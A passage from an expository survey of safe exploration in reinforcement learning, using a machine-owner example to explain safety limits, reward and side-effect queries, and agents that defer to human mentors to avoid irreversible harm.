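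The limit also fails if the laboratory tests sturdy machines and hers is fragile. There is then a 0.80 probability that all eleven tests succeed and she runs her fragile machine hard.

### When a limit prevents learning

A strict limit can block the observations that would show an action to be safe. Suppose the owner uses Moldovan and Abbeel's definition with a level of 0.95, and checks it again in each period. At even odds, one hard period reaches only 0.901, so she runs the machine gently. Gentle running gives her no information about p, so she will make the same calculation in every later period. She will never learn whether the machine is sturdy, even if it is and one hard period would reach 0.982.

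Bench tests can remove this block. After six tests without a break, the figure for one hard period is 0.945, and after seven it is just over 0.95. Seven clean tests, which cost 3.5, therefore allow her to run the machine hard. If she saves computing time by using the stricter, approximate calculation with the penalty, she needs thirteen clean tests, which cost 6.5.

At a required safety level of 0.99, no number of tests is enough. Even a machine that she knows to be sturdy reaches only 0.982, because it may break by chance. She has to accept a lower level, find a less dangerous way to run the machine, or keep running it gently.

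The same applies to a limit on the machine's whole life. If she always runs a sturdy machine hard, there is a 15 per cent chance that it will break before the business closes. A lifetime level of 0.9 therefore rules out always running the machine hard, even if she has perfect information.

An agent that can observe from a distance may not need to buy information. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grids, the safety limit at first kept the agent from moving south-east because it knew of no way back. The agent explored elsewhere, saw more of the map and found that the move was safe.

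In another grid, one unseen square would block the way back from the east at only one of its five possible heights. An agent with a safety level of 1 stayed away from the east, although it could have seen much more there. The penalty doubled the calculated risk from 20 to 40 per cent, so the agent went only when its safety level was low enough to allow for the higher figure. If the operator could buy an exact satellite measurement of that square, there would be an 80 per cent chance of finding the way back open, and then even an agent with a safety level of 1 could go.

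Noisy measurements can't make exploration possible at a safety level of 1, which requires certainty. On the Martian terrain, no safe exploration was possible at that level, presumably because the rover's beliefs about heights were normal distributions, which never rule out a slope that is too steep. Buying more measurements would make such a slope less likely but wouldn't rule it out, so the rover would still have to stay where it is.

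## Ask an expert before an irreversible step

Instead of running laboratory tests, the owner of the two-speed machine could show it to an engineer who has repaired many like it. Either option replaces a dangerous trial on her own machine. Suppose the engineer can tell a sturdy machine from a fragile one with 90 per cent accuracy. At even odds, his opinion is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 24.29 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 24.75, or 9.69, while ten laboratory tests are worth 8.58.

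Sometimes asking is the only safe way to learn. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example similar to Strehl and Littman's two separate worlds. One action is good, the other leads to a trap, and the agent can't tell which is which. Suppose the owner's machine had two unlabelled buttons, one that runs it gently and one that wrecks it. Pressing a button at random would be worth 30 on average, but if the previous operator could tell her which one to press, she would get 60.

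An agent can ask a person what an outcome is worth, whether a side effect is acceptable, or what to do now.

### Ask what an outcome is worth

A program can't learn how much its user minds breakdowns just by counting them. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that people find it extremely difficult to put exact numbers on their preferences. Their program therefore asks only yes-or-no questions, called bound queries, about whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least b. It can also phrase a query as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

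The program starts with a lower and an upper bound on each reward. Each time, it asks whether one reward is above the midpoint of its interval, so either answer halves that interval and leaves the others unchanged. The program then finds the minimax-regret policy for the rewards that are still possible. That policy's maximum regret is an upper bound on how much the user can lose if the questions stop there.

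In an invented example, a program runs a sturdy machine for its owner, and a break would also flood her workshop. The flood damage D is known only to be between 0 and 400. Running the machine hard is worth (10 − 0.02 × D) / 0.118, which is more than the 60 from running it gently if D is below 146. The program first asks the owner whether D is at least 200. If she says yes, hard running is worth at most 50.85, so the program can choose gentle running without learning D more precisely. If she says no, it asks about 100 and, if necessary, 150. The largest possible regret falls below 1 after at most three questions.

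When many rewards are unknown, the program also has to choose which one to ask about. The simplest rule picks the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's preferred rule multiplies each width by the expected number of discounted visits. It uses the larger of two visit counts, one under the program's current policy and the other under the rival policy that would make the user most regret the current one.

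In tests of both rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 50 unknown rewards, the preferred rule led to a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and to a near-optimal one after fewer than 50. It generated no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few. By the end, the intervals still had 68 per cent of their original total width. The simpler rule reduced this to 16 per cent, but regret fell more slowly because many of its questions concerned rewards that didn't matter.

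The second test concerned how to divide computing resources between two servers, and had 900 rewards. Each answer would require a lot of calculation by a server. When the program minimised regret, its regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the rewards. When it instead planned for the worst case and based its questions on that policy, the questions covered 68 per cent. Except at the very beginning, minimising regret even produced better worst-case values, because it led to more useful questions.

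The user may answer a different question from the one the program asked. Regan and Boutilier warn that people can confuse an immediate reward with its long-term consequences, a problem their method doesn't solve. Suppose the flood would do 120 of damage, so hard running is better. If the owner also includes the roughly 54 of future income she would lose with the machine, she will answer as if D were about 174. The program already counts that lost income, so it will count the loss twice and wrongly choose gentle running.

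### Ask whether a side effect is acceptable

A user who gives a robot a task rarely lists everything it must leave alone. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the robot's surroundings into free features, which the robot may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

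In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes require opening a door, and the faster ones also require moving one of two boxes, which may contain something fragile. The room has a third box and another closed door, but the robot has no reason to ask about them because it would leave both alone whatever the answer.

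To find the relevant features, the robot first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, and notes which ones its plan changes. It then locks different combinations of those features and plans again, adding any newly affected features to the list. The list is complete when the robot has covered every combination and no new feature appears. The example has four relevant features and 16 combinations, but the robot can skip 11 of the combinations because an earlier plan already gives the answer.

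The user may be willing to answer only one query about a few features, in which case the robot chooses the query with the smallest maximum regret. In an invented example, a safe detour is worth 3 and the carpet route 10. The routes through the door are worth 8 if the robot moves the first box, 7 if it moves the second and 5 if it walks around both. If the robot can ask about only one feature, it should ask about the carpet. At worst, the carpet is locked but the door is free, and the robot misses a gain of 2. Asking about the door instead could make it miss a gain of 7. If the robot can ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and the door.

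This method assumes the robot already has a safe route. The same researchers drop that assumption in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), where the robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. It knows the probability that each feature is free and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

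In one example, two routes share feature 1, which is free with probability 0.5. The upper route also changes feature 2 and the lower route feature 3, each free with probability 0.6. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because half of the time the answer rules out both routes. If feature 1 is free, the robot asks about feature 2 and, only if that is locked, about feature 3. Picking a route and first asking about the feature on it that is most likely to be free takes 2.24 questions on average.

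Finding the best order of questions is intractable in large problems, so Zhang and colleagues use two lists. The first gives the features that each possible route would change. If every route has a locked feature, no safe policy exists. The second gives the smallest groups of features that would block every route if the whole group were locked. In this example, the groups are feature 1 alone, and features 2 and 3 together. If every group has a free feature, a safe policy exists. The robot chooses questions that help it show that one of these conditions holds. In experiments, this method chose nearly optimal questions with much less computation than an exact method, and did better than other approximate methods.

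Both papers assume that the user's answers are correct. Saying "yes" by mistake lets the robot do the damage that the question was meant to prevent, whereas a mistaken "no" makes it miss a better route. If each "yes" has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a route that depends on three such answers has a 14 per cent chance of causing unwanted damage.

The robot must also know what its actions will change. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that pushes a box across a rug without knowing that this will dirty the rug. Such a robot would not know to ask about the rug.

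### Ask what to do now

An agent can also hand a step to an advisor, who chooses the action and takes it in the agent's place. The agent then observes both the action and the result. Kosoy calls this delegation.

The advisor has to be what Kosoy calls "sane". He must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state he must have more than some minimum probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. He doesn't have to be good at the task. If no action leads into a trap, an advisor who chooses at random is sane, so an agent that always delegated to him could do badly forever.

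Kosoy's algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. It uses posterior sampling, but before the agent acts directly, it checks the planned action against every hypothesis that is still plausible. If the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent delegates to the advisor. Since the advisor avoids traps, an action that the advisor might take under every plausible hypothesis is safe.

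The bound on average loss per period, compared with the optimal policy, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 therefore divides the bound by about 3.2 and multiplies the number of delegations by the same factor. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the bound.

These results concern long horizons. As γ approaches 1, even a sturdy machine isn't worth running hard, because it would eventually break. Above γ = 0.971, gentle running is better for both types. The theorem applies only above that level, so an owner with γ = 0.9 can't use it to decide whether to risk hard running.

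### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the requirement that the environment be a finite MDP. The agent has a countable list of possible worlds, which must include the true one. At each step, it collects the most probable worlds until they cover a chosen share β of its posterior, then finds the robust policy for that set. With β = 0.95, the machine's owner would plan for both types after reading the log, because the probability that her machine is sturdy is only 0.83.

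The agent decides whether to defer to a mentor by sampling one possible world and one possible description of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's worst-case value plus a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor would from the same point, and its probability of deferring falls to zero.

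Like the PAC-MDP guarantee for optimistic algorithms, this one doesn't rule out traps. A separate theorem covers disasters that have never happened before. For each such disaster E, the chance that the agent ever causes it for the first time by its own action is at most:

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world. The list also contains a twin of that world in which all rewards become zero forever once E happens, and c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. Until E happens, each observation has the same probability in both worlds, so the agent cannot tell them apart. If β is high enough, the agent keeps planning for the twin and avoids E even if nobody has told it that E is bad.

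The required level of pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, β must be at least 0.99995 to bring the limit down to 5 per cent. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could first watch the mentor act for a long time, which would raise the probability it assigns to the true world before it starts acting. They don't offer a practical algorithm, and they don't bound the number of questions the agent asks in any finite period.

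### Ask when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between situations instead of a list of possible worlds. In each round, the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor. Its goal is to avoid catastrophe in every round.

They first prove that even a mentor who is always safe isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 30,000 short sections, each with its own right action. The agent faces a million situations but asks only 1,000 questions, so it has to guess in at least 29,000 sections. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 120,000, an agent that is wrong half of the time has only about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. More generally, if the agent asks about an ever smaller share of situations, its worst-case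 chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to zero.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that isn't too complex to learn. It also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which means that using the mentor's advice from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. They argue that people learn this way too. If an X-ray spot of 3.1 mm is far more dangerous than one of 3 mm, a good description of the two cases should place them far apart.

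*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. The agent learns to predict the mentor's action by asking at random times. Before it follows a prediction, it looks for an earlier answer that recommended the same action in a state within a set distance of the current one. If it finds none, it asks the mentor.

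The random questions limit how often the agent predicts wrongly, and the distance rule limits the damage from each mistake. Suppose states differ in one dimension, L is 1 and the agent acts for a million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it makes about 32 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total is about 3 percentage points above the mentor's. Both this added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question fall towards zero as the number of steps grows.

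The number of questions rises steeply with the number of dimensions. The table shows the share of a million steps on which the agent would ask, again without constants and logarithmic factors:

| Dimensions | 2024 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

An agent that describes a patient or a road with ten numbers might therefore need help on every other step. The bounds cover the worst case, so they don't show how often the agent would ask in practice.

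Plaut and colleagues measure regret by letting the agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow their own paths. If the agent enters a trap that the mentor would avoid, all the lost reward counts. The three approaches compare as follows:

| Work | Helper | Questions | Guarantee about traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | About (1 − γ)^(−1/4) in total | Average loss against the optimal policy, including losses from traps, goes to zero as γ approaches 1 |
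| Cohen and Hutter | Any policy on the agent's list | Probability falls to zero, with no limit for a finite period | Agent probably never causes a new disaster by its own action |
| Plaut and colleagues | Fixed policy from a learnable class, with advice that carries over to similar states | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in T steps with n dimensions | Average loss against the helper, including losses from traps, goes to zero as T grows |

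Plaut and colleagues object that Kosoy's method needs a finite number of states, while a real agent may never see exactly the same state twice. But Kosoy's agent can become nearly optimal with a mediocre advisor, while their agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor.

### When the helper is wrong, tired, late or unsure

A buyer who overrates an adviser may pay more than the advice is worth. An owner who thinks her engineer is right 90 per cent of the time would pay up to 9.69 for his opinion. If he is right only 60 per cent of the time, his opinion is worth 2.34, and below about 50.5 per cent she would do better to ignore him.

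A second opinion may not help much. If two engineers are each right 90 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the second adds only 0.02 to the value of the first. When they disagree, the owner is back to even odds. A third engineer, who can settle disagreements, adds another 1.7. Asking the same engineer again adds nothing if he repeats his mistake.

*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested agents that learned from the data of unreliable experts. At worst, a mistaken expert chose uniformly among all the actions, and the agents gained nothing from its data. A deliberately misleading expert could convince agents that they were in a different world, making them perform worse than agents with no expert data.

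A single wrong answer can also make Regan and Boutilier's program miscalculate regret. If the flood would do 100 of damage but the owner says it would do at least 200, the program calculates that gentle running has no regret, when its true regret is 7.8. Regan and Boutilier left the handling of wrong answers to later work, and suggested checking how sensitive the regret is to them.

Delegation carries a more immediate risk, because the advisor acts on the real system. If he presses the wrong button, the machine is wrecked before the agent can learn from his mistake. Kosoy's conditions rule this out, but Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows it, because the theorem covers only disasters that the agent itself causes. Plaut and colleagues let the mentor make mistakes, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. In their 2024 paper, they say that high-stakes applications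 should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

A tired helper may answer the same question differently in the evening than in the morning. Kosoy's advisor can act at random, but his probabilities depend only on the current state. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. A helper who slips on average once in 10,000 answers would have a 96 per cent chance of at least one slip over the roughly 32,000 questions in the one-dimensional example. Cohen and Hutter's mentor may change over time, as long as the agent's list includes a description of how he changes, but the agent is then only guaranteed to match the tired mentor.

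All three theorems on asking what to do assume that help arrives before the agent has to act. If the owner with two unlabelled buttons can leave the machine off while she waits, each period of delay reduces the value of an answer by a tenth. Waiting up to six periods for a certain answer is worthwhile, since its value falls from 60 to about 32 in that time. If the answer takes seven periods, she would have done better to press a button at random at the start. A driver about to crash can't wait at all, so an agent in that position has to ask before the danger arises.

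Some helpers don't know the answer. Regan and Boutilier's program can accept "I'm not sure" as evidence that the reward is close to the number in the question. That works if the user is nearly indifferent, but not if she has no idea. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even if he would never carry it out himself. They therefore have the mentor choose actions instead of approving the agent's plans.

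Even a helper who knows the answer may be unable to express it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person who knows what she wants and a machine that must infer it from her actions. If she has two signals for three possible preferences, and her preference can change adversarially from round to round, then in some games every learning algorithm loses at least a sixth of a unit per round on average. More practice can't eliminate this loss, because two signals can't distinguish three preferences in a single round.

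If no suitable helper is available, the agent may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain instead of asking a mentor, who may be too expensive to use at scale. An algorithm that always starts by exploring can have infinite expected regret, so the agent should abstain when a situation looks too unfamiliar. With this approach, it can learn successfully if situations are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. But if every situation is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to find out which actions are worthwhile.
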